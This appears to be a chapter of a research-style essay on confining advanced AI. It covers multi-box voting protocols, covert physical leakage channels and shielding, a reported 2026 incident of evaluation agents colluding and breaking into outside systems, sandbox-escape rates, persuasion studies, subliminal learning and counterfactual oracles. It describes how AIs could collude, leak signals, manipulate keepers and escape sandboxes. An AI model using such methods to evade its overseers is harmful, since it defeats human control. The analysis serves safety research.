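Another design prevents any contact between people and the AIs. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and letting them communicate only through a shared record. Each AI can ask to modify itself and can post a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it will act as people want. The others vote on each request and proof without seeing one another's votes. An AI that hides a message in a post faces immediate termination, and whoever reports it earns a very large reputation reward.

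Nobody outside knows which votes are right, so the protocol looks for the largest set of AIs that usually agree with one another. It treats the majority view in this *consistent group* as the truth and adjusts every AI's reputation accordingly. To get out, an AI needs a high reputation and a proof accepted by several other high-reputation AIs.

Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre was flat. Truthful students give the same answer, while liars who have not agreed on one beforehand probably won't.

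A theorem bounds the chance of error in the comparison, assuming that honest AIs make independent mistakes and that any pair including a dishonest AI agrees only half the time. If each honest AI is wrong on 10% of items, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A threshold of 66% agreement then separates the honest AIs from the rest. With ten AIs, at least two of them honest, the chance of misclassifying any of them is at most 1.1% after 200 items and about 0.01% after 300.

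The protocol depends mostly on the second assumption, which is hard to believe. Six AIs that approved every item would always agree with one another. If the other four were honest, the six could form the largest group, and the protocol would treat their votes as the truth. They would not need to communicate, because "approve everything" is an obvious plan, much like the ones Yudkowsky expected Christiano's genies to find.

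A subtler AI could vote honestly on 99 items out of 100 and lie only on the most important one, such as whether to release another AI. Its agreement with an honest AI would fall from 82% to about 81%, so it would stay in the consistent group. If most of the group lied on the same item, a hostile AI could be released.

The shared record is also a high-bandwidth channel, since the proofs are long texts in ordinary language. Negozio argues that hidden messages nobody detects do not matter, because "undetected means unreceived". But an intended reader that expected to gain more from an escape than from a better reputation might notice a message and choose not to report it.

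Negozio does not say how to build the boxes and acknowledges that having more of them raises the chance that at least one AI will escape. If ten boxes each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 10%.

### How a computer leaks

A processor draws more current when it works harder. The extra current heats the chip, and the fan speeds up to cool it. Changing currents also produce faint radio waves and magnetic fields, and make some components hum. A program that alternates between heavy computation and idling can therefore create a pattern that a thermometer, microphone, antenna or electricity meter might detect, while a listener needs only a clock to read a timing channel.

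Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that uses its cooling fan to send Morse code. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many such channels, including ones that send data through heat (*BitWhisper*, 2015), fan noise (*Fansmitter*, 2016), radio waves from a display cable (*AirHopper*, 2014) and the mains supply (*PowerHammer*, 2018). The last column of the table gives the time each channel would need to send a one-page message of 500 words, or about 5,000 bits at 10 bits per word.

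| Channel | Reported rate | Where the receiver was | Time for one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 centimetres away | 26 to 208 days |
| Fan noise | Up to 900 bits per hour | Up to 8 metres away | 5.6 hours or more |
| Radio from a display cable | 104 to 480 bits per second | 1 to 7 metres away | 10 to 48 seconds |
| Mains supply | 10 bits per second | At the building's electrical panel | 8 minutes |
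| Mains supply | 1,000 bits per second | On the line that feeds the computer | 5 seconds |

Researchers have confirmed that some channels work at up to 87.5 metres and suspect that others reach hundreds of metres.

The researchers in these experiments controlled both ends of the channel and knew what signal to look for, whereas a boxed AI may have nobody listening. Babcock and colleagues worry that it might reach someone anyway, for instance by varying its power use to shape a graph that an engineer later looks at. An untrained staff member might then do something that seems harmless, such as plugging in a cable. A superintelligence might also find faster codes than the researchers did, so the table does not set an upper limit on what it could send.

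### How much leakage is tolerable?

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) set limits on covert channels in computers that held both secret and less secret material. It described a channel as high-bandwidth if it carried more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It accepted channels of less than one bit per second in most settings, because removing them all could be very expensive. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, published by the National Computer Security Center in 1993, advised manufacturers and evaluators on meeting the requirements.

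According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the US government's current catalogue of security controls still includes an exercise in which organisations look for possible covert channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. None of the standard sets of controls includes this exercise, not even the set for high-impact systems.

A limit of one bit per second is far too high for an AI box. At that rate, the AI could send a 256-bit secret key in a little over four minutes, a page in 83 minutes, and about 6,300 pages in a year. The limit made more sense against a spy who wanted to copy whole archives of documents.

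The *k*-fold limit on the risk from short answers sets an even stricter standard. If a random sequence carries a one-in-a-million risk, the limit guarantees nothing after 20 bits. A channel that leaks one bit per second reaches 20 bits in 20 seconds, and the fastest heat channel in the table reaches it in two and a half hours. This applies only if the bits reach someone, or something, that reacts to them.

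### Noise, distance and shielding

Keepers can make a known channel as slow as they like. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy, notes that sending data reliably through a noisy covert channel requires an error-correcting code and that a single bit may take considerable processing. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the best that any code can do. For a signal in ordinary random noise, the maximum rate in bits per second is

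*C* = *B* log2(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise.

Suppose an AI can use a frequency range of 1,000 hertz and its signal is as strong as the noise (*S*/*N* = 1). It can then send up to 1,000 bits per second. If the keepers add shielding that cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten billion, the limit falls to about 4.5 bits per year, and a page would take about 1,100 years. In open space, moving the receiver ten times farther away cuts the power by another factor of 100, so each bit takes about 22 years. Extra noise has the same effect as a weaker signal.

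Lampson was right that a suitable code can carry a message through any nonzero effect, but the message can take longer to send than the AI will ever run.

Each channel requires a separate calculation, because a barrier that blocks one may do little against another. For example, a Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves but lets slowly changing magnetic fields through. Guri's team has used such fields to send data out of a Faraday cage.

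Cohen, one of the designers of Boxed Myopic AI, tried to start from physics instead of listing individual channels. In his sketch, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum between each box and the next and a Faraday cage around the outside. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up, which would presumably kill the operator.

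Cohen assumed that information can travel only by moving matter, light or gravitational waves. The glass and vacuums stop matter, and the cage stops light. The person and equipment inside have limited energy, which limits the strength of any other signal, so the keepers can work out how much noise would mask it.

A critic replied that people can prove an escape impossible only under a particular theory of physics, and that a superintelligence may understand physics better than they do. Cohen accepted that his argument needed a physical assumption, but thought the assumption extremely likely to hold for a person or computer with a limited supply of energy. If scientists discovered a new way to send information, the keepers could shut the AI down or redesign the box, but they would not know what to look for if the AI discovered it first.

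Cohen at first thought that an unknown channel would not matter, since nobody would be listening on it. He withdrew the point after a critic replied that the channel might move objects directly or feed into another channel. A chapter on confinement in Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) also lists attacks that go beyond current physics as possible escape routes.

The two sides agree about known channels, which engineers can measure and weaken. They disagree about how likely it is that an unknown channel exists, and engineers cannot settle that by measuring the known ones.

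### Which leaks encryption closes

As long as the hardness assumption holds, Christiano's proof covers every side channel of the encrypted run, including undiscovered ones, but it does not cover the machine that handles the secret key. In 2014, Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered full 4,096-bit RSA keys by listening to laptops decrypt messages that the researchers had chosen. The attack took less than an hour, and it worked from four metres away with a sensitive microphone. FHE uses different mathematics, but its keys must also pass through ordinary hardware.

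The AI never runs on the key machine, so a leak from that machine would be an accident rather than a message from the AI. To exploit it, somebody would need the key and a copy of the encrypted data. The keepers can keep the machine in another building and switch it on only to create the keys and decrypt approved results, which is much easier than shielding a data centre that runs for months.

The checker is safe from eavesdroppers while it runs under encryption. If the keepers save time by decrypting the answer and checking it on an ordinary computer, that computer's running time and power use may depend on the answer's contents. The AI may have chosen an answer that produces a particular pattern in them, which could influence people outside even if the answer is rejected and nobody reads it. To prevent this, the keepers need to shield the computer and make every check take the same amount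 of time.

In a box based on secure multi-party computation (MPC), a leak from one computer is harmless, but matching leaks from two computers are dangerous if they reach the same listener. Terrisse recommends placing the computers a kilometre apart, far beyond the confirmed leak range of 87.5 metres, but warns that even this may not be enough. He also suggests Faraday cages, signal jammers and underground sites.

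### Software sandboxes in 2026

The AI agents that companies test today usually run in software sandboxes, which Babcock and colleagues class as light containment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

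OpenAI's own research computers were also affected. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on them, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

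The agents did not need unknown physics or a signal hidden in a processor's heat. The episode also counts against Negozio's protocol, which depends on isolated AIs being unable to coordinate, although his boxes are meant to be much stricter than the ones in this episode. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that existing sandboxes were not designed for AIs spread over many connected machines.

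Later tests of individual models gave more encouraging results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

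The drop from 39% to 3.1% shows that developers can make a model much less likely to try to leave its sandbox, but not that the sandbox would hold a model that tried. Even 3.1% is a high rate for a system that people use often. If the model had 100 similar opportunities and its choices were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of taking at least one.

Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

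## Manipulation through permitted answers

Even a box with no leaks lets permitted answers out, and people act on them. An AI that cares about what happens next can choose its answers for their effects without breaking any rule about format or length.

The most obvious way for the AI to manipulate its keepers is to persuade them. If they asked for a report on a disease, it could write an accurate one and include a convincing argument that it could stop the next epidemic if they connected it to hospital records.

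A true answer that contains no argument can still serve the AI through its side effects. Suppose the keepers ask for one weakness in their computer network, and there are ten. A checker would accept any of the ten, so the AI can name the one whose repair brings an outside contractor into the room with the box.

An answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. If the AI forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it forecasts that the bank will survive, they leave their money there. Either forecast would prove correct, so an AI rewarded for accuracy can pick whichever it prefers.

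The answers may also influence another AI. If the keepers train a second AI on them, it may acquire the first one's traits, even if a person who inspects the answers finds nothing unusual.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky used a role-playing game to test whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. People had told him that they would refuse, whatever the AI said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours with a gatekeeper who held this view, and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum for keeping him in.

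Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, having won three of five games in total.

The first two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI's player cannot offer real money or make real threats, although the character may promise or threaten anything. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words does not count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced.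 If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can claim to provide one, and both players treat it as real.

Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree, and Yudkowsky has never explained how he won. He wanted to stop readers from deciding that the argument would not have worked on them. But the secrecy also stops readers from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might, for example, have done so because a win for the AI would publicise the dangers of AI, a motive that would not help a real AI escape.

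The games show that some people who are sure they would refuse to release the AI end up agreeing to, which is the claim Yudkowsky set out to test. They provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, Yudkowsky's three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeeper who lost the third game still supported boxing, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat a gatekeeper with a strong reason outside the game to win.

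Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat, and another player reported three wins and three losses as the AI by the end of 2013. The few transcripts that players have published apparently all come from games the gatekeeper won.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Escaping a real box could be easier than winning the game, because a superintelligence would presumably argue better than he did and could escape by trickery as well as by consent. It could also be harder, because real keepers could walk away or require several people to agree, which the standard rules forbid. The games also don't test short answers, since the AI's player could write for two hours.

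### Conversation or a single message

Researchers have since measured persuasion by language models in experiments with control groups. For box designers, the most relevant experiments compare a conversation to a single fixed message, because many boxes would allow only the message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that talking with an AI changed people's political opinions more than reading a message it had written. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after an AI tried to persuade them. Some chatted with it, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, while others read a 200-word message. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that a message moved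 people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, so a message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The paper reports 76,977 participants across its three experiments. A later summary, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357, perhaps because some people took part more than once.

Four other experiments found no clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools, in either a six-turn exchange or one generic message. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tried to moderate people's views on immigration, and gave the chatbot the same arguments that other participants read as plain text. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) was conducted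 in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and its single message responded to each participant's own reasons.

| Study | People in each group | After a conversation | After a fixed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | About 1,800 in each of two experiments, split among six groups | Opinions moved about 2.5 to 4 points | No clear difference |
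| Walter | 287 chatted, 277 read | Polarisation fell by about 10 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | 50 chatted, 50 read | People changed 19.2% of their answers | People changed 18.4% |
| Costello and colleagues | 336 chatted, 364 read | Belief in the conspiracy theory fell | The effect held up |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a message moves people by 3 points and a conversation is 41% more persuasive, the difference is 1.2 points, which those experiments could easily have missed. Havin and Kleinman's groups of 50 were far too small to detect such a gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares AI with human persuaders, also found no significant difference between formats, but it had only eight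 cases with single messages and four with conversations.

The amount of information may explain part of the gap. A seven-turn conversation can contain many more facts than 200 words, and Hackenburg and colleagues found the models persuaded best when they made the most factual claims. Walter kept the arguments the same and found no significant gap. The format may still matter somewhat. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay or a chat, and people who chatted came away thinking the topic was more important.

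### What a limit on length would achieve

A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. The researchers then made the AI write like a human debater, cutting its average reply from 294 words to 55 and making it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. This reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, the same as the coached debaters achieved.

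Over the six or seven turns of each conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words and the restricted AI about 350. Cutting more than 80% of the text removed only about 30% of the effect. The researchers changed length and speed together, so shortening the messages alone may reduce the effect even less. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, roughly halving the length of the replies did not substantially reduce the effect, but a group of 137 people was only large enough to detect a big reduction.

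The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. A rough extrapolation from these two figures alone suggests that each halving of the number of claims reduces the persuasive effect by about 2.6 points, and that a single claim would have almost no effect. None of these experiments tested an answer of one word or one bit. But if the extrapolation holds, keepers would gain little by cutting a long report to a page, and a limit would have to be very tight to prevent persuasion.

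Allowing only true statements would not be enough either. Costello and colleagues weakened their AI's effect substantially only when they told it to argue without facts or evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, instructing a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

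To get someone to open the box, an AI must change their behaviour, not just their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. But AI can affect behaviour. When Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a £1 bonus, talking to an AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

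Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Keepers could reduce the AI's influence by waiting several months before they act on an argument for loosening its confinement, as long as the AI cannot renew the argument in the meantime.

Little depended on these people's answers, and the AI systems were far from superintelligent. The experiments therefore cannot show that a trained gatekeeper would give in, or that a superintelligence could not persuade one with a single sentence.

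### Traits hidden in numbers

Persuasion requires a reader who understands the message, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a kind of influence that works without understanding. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained another model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

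Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in a small Google model. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A likely reason is that the numbers reflect the teacher's weights in ways too faint for a person to see, and a student that starts with the same weights moves closer to the teacher as it learns to imitate it. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, a different training method might prevent it.

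A filter that accepts only numbers therefore does not make a boxed AI's output safe to use as training data. The AI would not have to intend any harm, because the teacher in these experiments was only continuing a sequence. Keepers can reduce the danger by never training a related model on the boxed AI's output. A tight limit on bits also helps, because a training set of 10,000 lines, each with ten numbers from 0 to 999, can carry about a million bits, far more than any low-bandwidth oracle could send.

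### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a way to get long answers from an AI oracle without giving it a reason to manipulate anyone. They start from a design in which the keepers switch the oracle off before they read its answer. This is safe because the oracle gains nothing by influencing them, but useless because it has no reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle is occasionally rewarded for accuracy, but only when nobody reads the answer.

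Suppose the keepers want to know a company's share price in three months. Call the price *F* and the oracle's answer *o*. Once the oracle has answered, a random process determines what happens next.

1. Usually, the system gives the oracle a reward of 0 and shuts it down. Only then do the keepers read the answer.
2. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*, *E*. An automatic program keeps the answer, waits three months, looks up the share price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

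The reward is therefore

*R* = *I_E* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I_E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and *S* is the score for accuracy.

If 1% of answers are erased, the keepers read the other 99%. The oracle's reward for the answers they read is 0 whatever the keepers do, so it gains nothing by putting a persuasive message in one. In an erased answer, such a message would reach nobody and lower the oracle's score. The oracle therefore does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer.

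This works only if the oracle cannot predict whether an erasure will happen. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would earn a reward of 0, and it would have no reason to give an honest one.

The score also has to reward honesty about uncertain events. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports the expected value of *F*. One such rule subtracts the square of the error. Suppose the share price has a 70% chance of being 100 and a 30% chance of being 50, so its expected value is 85. The oracle loses 525 points on average if it answers 85, 750 if it answers 100, and 1,750 if it answers 50.

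They also give a general recipe for such rules. Take any smooth function *g* whose graph always curves upwards, and let *g*′ be its slope. Then

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) *g*′(*o*)

is a proper scoring rule. If *g*(*o*) = *o*², it works out as *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². In an erasure the oracle's answer cannot affect *F*, so the best it can do is to make the squared error small.

With any of these rules, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. This also stops the oracle from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts. If it is asked whether a bank will fail, it has to predict what depositors would do without a forecast, even if either prediction would come true once they read it.

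The keepers can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores, and the design sets no limit on the length of the answers. They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², an oracle that honestly reports the chance of the outcome it names scores 0.25 on average for an outcome with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so it names the most likely outcome.

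Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle as one case of a more general method. The AI works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes that action in the real world.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people saw the prediction, the company instead made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit.

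For example, suppose a company would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If the oracle publicly predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the prediction makes it wrong.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its average squared error in them fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the public episodes, where people saw the prediction. Once the network has learned the erased profits perfectly, each public profit is 1.3 times the prediction. For the first company, the oracle predicts 25 and the profit is 32.5. By the experiment's formula, the average squared error in public episodes settles at about 19.

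An oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would instead predict 10.5 for the company that would otherwise make 6, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be exactly right, but only because the oracle had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this, but as a result its public predictions are persistently wrong.

Here, every public profit is 1.3 times the prediction, so the companies stay in the same order and an investor could still use the ranking. The order could change if some companies reacted more strongly to forecasts than others. The experiment also could not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network could only output a number and had no reader to deceive.

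The graph's horizontal axis counts only erased episodes, which makes learning look faster than it would be in use. If 1% of episodes were erased, 500 erasures would take about 50,000 questions.

### Questions that a program can score

After an erasure, the automatic program must be able to find the right answer without help from anyone who has read the oracle's answer. Share prices and election results are suitable because a program can look them up. If the keepers ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment after each erasure, or the oracle has no reason to predict the result correctly. A question like "What is the best way to govern a country?" has no result to look up.

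The scoring program must also be impossible to manipulate. It handles the oracle's answer during an erasure, so a bug might let a specially written answer produce a perfect score or send a message out. The keepers can make this much less likely by accepting only a number of fixed length. A long text would give the oracle far more opportunities to exploit a bug, a problem Christiano's checker also faces.

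The source of the result needs protection for the same reason. If the program reads share prices from a website, anyone who can alter the website can alter the reward. An outside AI could influence the oracle by offering it a better score for certain answers.

An erasure also leaves the keepers without an answer, and they must not ask another oracle the same question. If they did, and each oracle's answer had a 1% chance of being erased, people would read the second answer 99% of the time. The first oracle would then be predicting a world that almost certainly contains a forecast, which would make self-fulfilling predictions possible again.

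Like the low-bandwidth oracle, this design needs an AI that cares only about the current episode. One with long-term goals would give up a small chance of a good score to influence the 99 answers that people read. Even an oracle with exactly the right goals could pass on its traits through subliminal learning, which requires no motive, if the keepers used its answers as training data.

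## How useful a confined AI would be

A securely confined AI is of little use if its operators have nothing worth asking it. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two oracles he and O'Rourke had designed, and the entries give a fair idea of what such oracles could do.

### Armstrong's contest

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) announced prizes of $350 each for the best question for a counterfactual oracle and the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants had to explain how the oracle would earn its reward within a single episode. In a reminder shortly before the deadline, Armstrong added that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer.

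Armstrong's example was choosing among a million AI-safety projects. A counterfactual oracle names the team it predicts will do best. If an erasure hides its answer, the keepers fund two random teams for a year and compare them. An ideal reward-maximiser would answer this well, but a system that learns from experience would get almost no feedback. If 1% of answers are hidden, the answer is hidden and the named team is one of the two funded in only one case out of 50 million.

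Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) awarded the counterfactual prize to Wei Dai. One of Wei Dai's entries asks the oracle to predict the most popular posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, a program waits for the real posts and scores the prediction by how closely it resembles them. When there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts months before they would otherwise have written them.

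Armstrong found that the best counterfactual entries all had the oracle tell people what they would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. This could speed up research a great deal, but it uses a superintelligence to imitate people.

Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with a participant called William_S. In Wei Dai's entry, the oracle names a place on Earth and where to look there, such as "basement" or "browser history". Investigators search there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. In William_S's entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI and the oracle picks one. They spend time on that criticism and on another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its pick was more useful. Both entries use the AI to direct people's attention and leave the judgement to them.

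### Messages from a bad future

cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller prizes, for finding a flaw in counterfactual oracles. In the entry, the oracle's keepers promise that if its answer stays hidden, then a week later they will write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But if a hostile AI were to escape during that week, it might write the message instead, and an accurate oracle would give the keepers the AI's message a week early.

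The danger grows if people use oracles all the time. Next week's message might include a prediction from another oracle about the week after, and so on. A hostile AI that appears in ten weeks could then influence people today through a chain of ten messages.

The participants found that they could partly fix this by not using week-long oracles for a week after any erasure. Each oracle predicts what would happen after an erasure. Under this rule, nobody would read another oracle's answer during the week it predicts, so no chain could form. But a hostile AI that appears within that first week could still send its message.

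Wei Dai pointed out that counterfactual oracles also cannot predict a disaster severe enough to disable their own scoring system, so people who rely on them for warnings may feel safer than they are.

Christiano, who won $50 for criticising another entry, questioned the reasoning behind the whole contest. Entrants argued that the oracle would not manipulate anyone because manipulation would not earn it a higher reward. Christiano asked which systems training would produce, because a system can score well in training without having the reward as its goal.

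### What ten bits can buy

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate drugs, only one of which works, and can test 50 a year. Testing them in random order takes ten years on average. An honest oracle can identify the right one in about 10 bits, since log2 1,000 is 9.97, and the laboratory can confirm it with one test. If a hostile oracle names a useless candidate, the laboratory wastes about a week testing it. If it names a candidate with a hidden danger, the *k*-fold limit still applies, so the risk is at most 1,000 times that of a random choice.

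If none of the 1,000 candidates works, the ten bits are worthless and the laboratory needs a new design. Specifying a protein of 500 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes about 2,200 bits. Twenty pages of instructions for making and testing it take another 100,000 bits, at 10 bits per word. The laboratory can run the same tests on the new drug, but nobody can read through every possible design in advance, and the *k*-fold limit no longer guarantees anything.

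The table compares some other questions, several of them from the contest.

| Question | Approximate bits | How people check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI prove this theorem? | 1 | A program checks the proof inside the box |
| Which of 32 criticisms of a plan is most useful? | 5 | People compare it with a random one |
| Which of 1,000 drugs works? | 10 | Trials |
| Which of a million projects deserves funding? | 20 | People also fund a random one and compare the results |
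| Where is the worst bug in a million lines of code, and which of ten types is it? | 23 | Experts inspect that line |
| Where on Earth is there evidence of the most serious crime? | 49 | Investigators search the place |
| What will a forum's ten best posts be next month? | 200,000 | After an erasure, a program compares the prediction with the real posts |

The crime figure is based on an oracle naming a 10-metre square and one of 100 places to look within it. With so many answers to choose from, the oracle could pick one about 500 trillion times as risky as a random answer, so the *k*-fold limit gives no protection. The keepers would have to be sure that no search was dangerous, even though a hostile oracle could send investigators into any building on Earth.

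*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few bits from a stronger AI can help a weaker one. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted a problem, asked a stronger model, Opus, ten yes-or-no questions, and revised its solution. The ten one-bit answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. A typical full answer from Opus to a competition mathematics problem contains about 18,000 bits.

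Much of this improvement came from asking the questions, since Haiku did nearly as well on the easier sets when it answered them itself. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten made little difference, because Haiku often asked the wrong ones. In one case, it carefully checked every step of a solution whose starting point was mistaken. People questioning a superintelligence would also struggle to ask the right questions, and unlike Haiku, they could not assume that the answers were honest.

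### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubts that any answer people could safely check would be useful enough. In the essay *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, he expects that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to. He argues that the first group therefore has to use its AI to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal act. His example, which he does not recommend, is destroying all the world's graphics processors. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

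If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they would not need the AI. The AI's plan must therefore rely on facts that people do not know, so they cannot work out everything the plan would do. Yudkowsky compares them to someone in the 13th century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He concludes that people cannot check any output powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs.

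This is Chalmers's dilemma with a much higher standard of usefulness, since a cure for cancer would be very valuable but would not stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky makes the point that safety alone is not enough by remarking that a sponge is also very safe.

Machine-checked proofs look like an exception, because people can trust a proof they could never have found or even read. A sceptic can still ask which theorem would stop a rival. Quick answers about what is provable could advance some fields of mathematics by decades. But AI safety researchers seldom have a precise theorem that lacks only a proof, because most of their work is finding the right thing to prove. If they also let the AI suggest theorems, it has far more influence over what they build.

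### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) disputes both the claim about checking and the need for a pivotal act. He writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. For example, people can test whether a quantum computer works without being able to build one. He also thinks AI systems could reduce the danger without a single decisive act, by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow.

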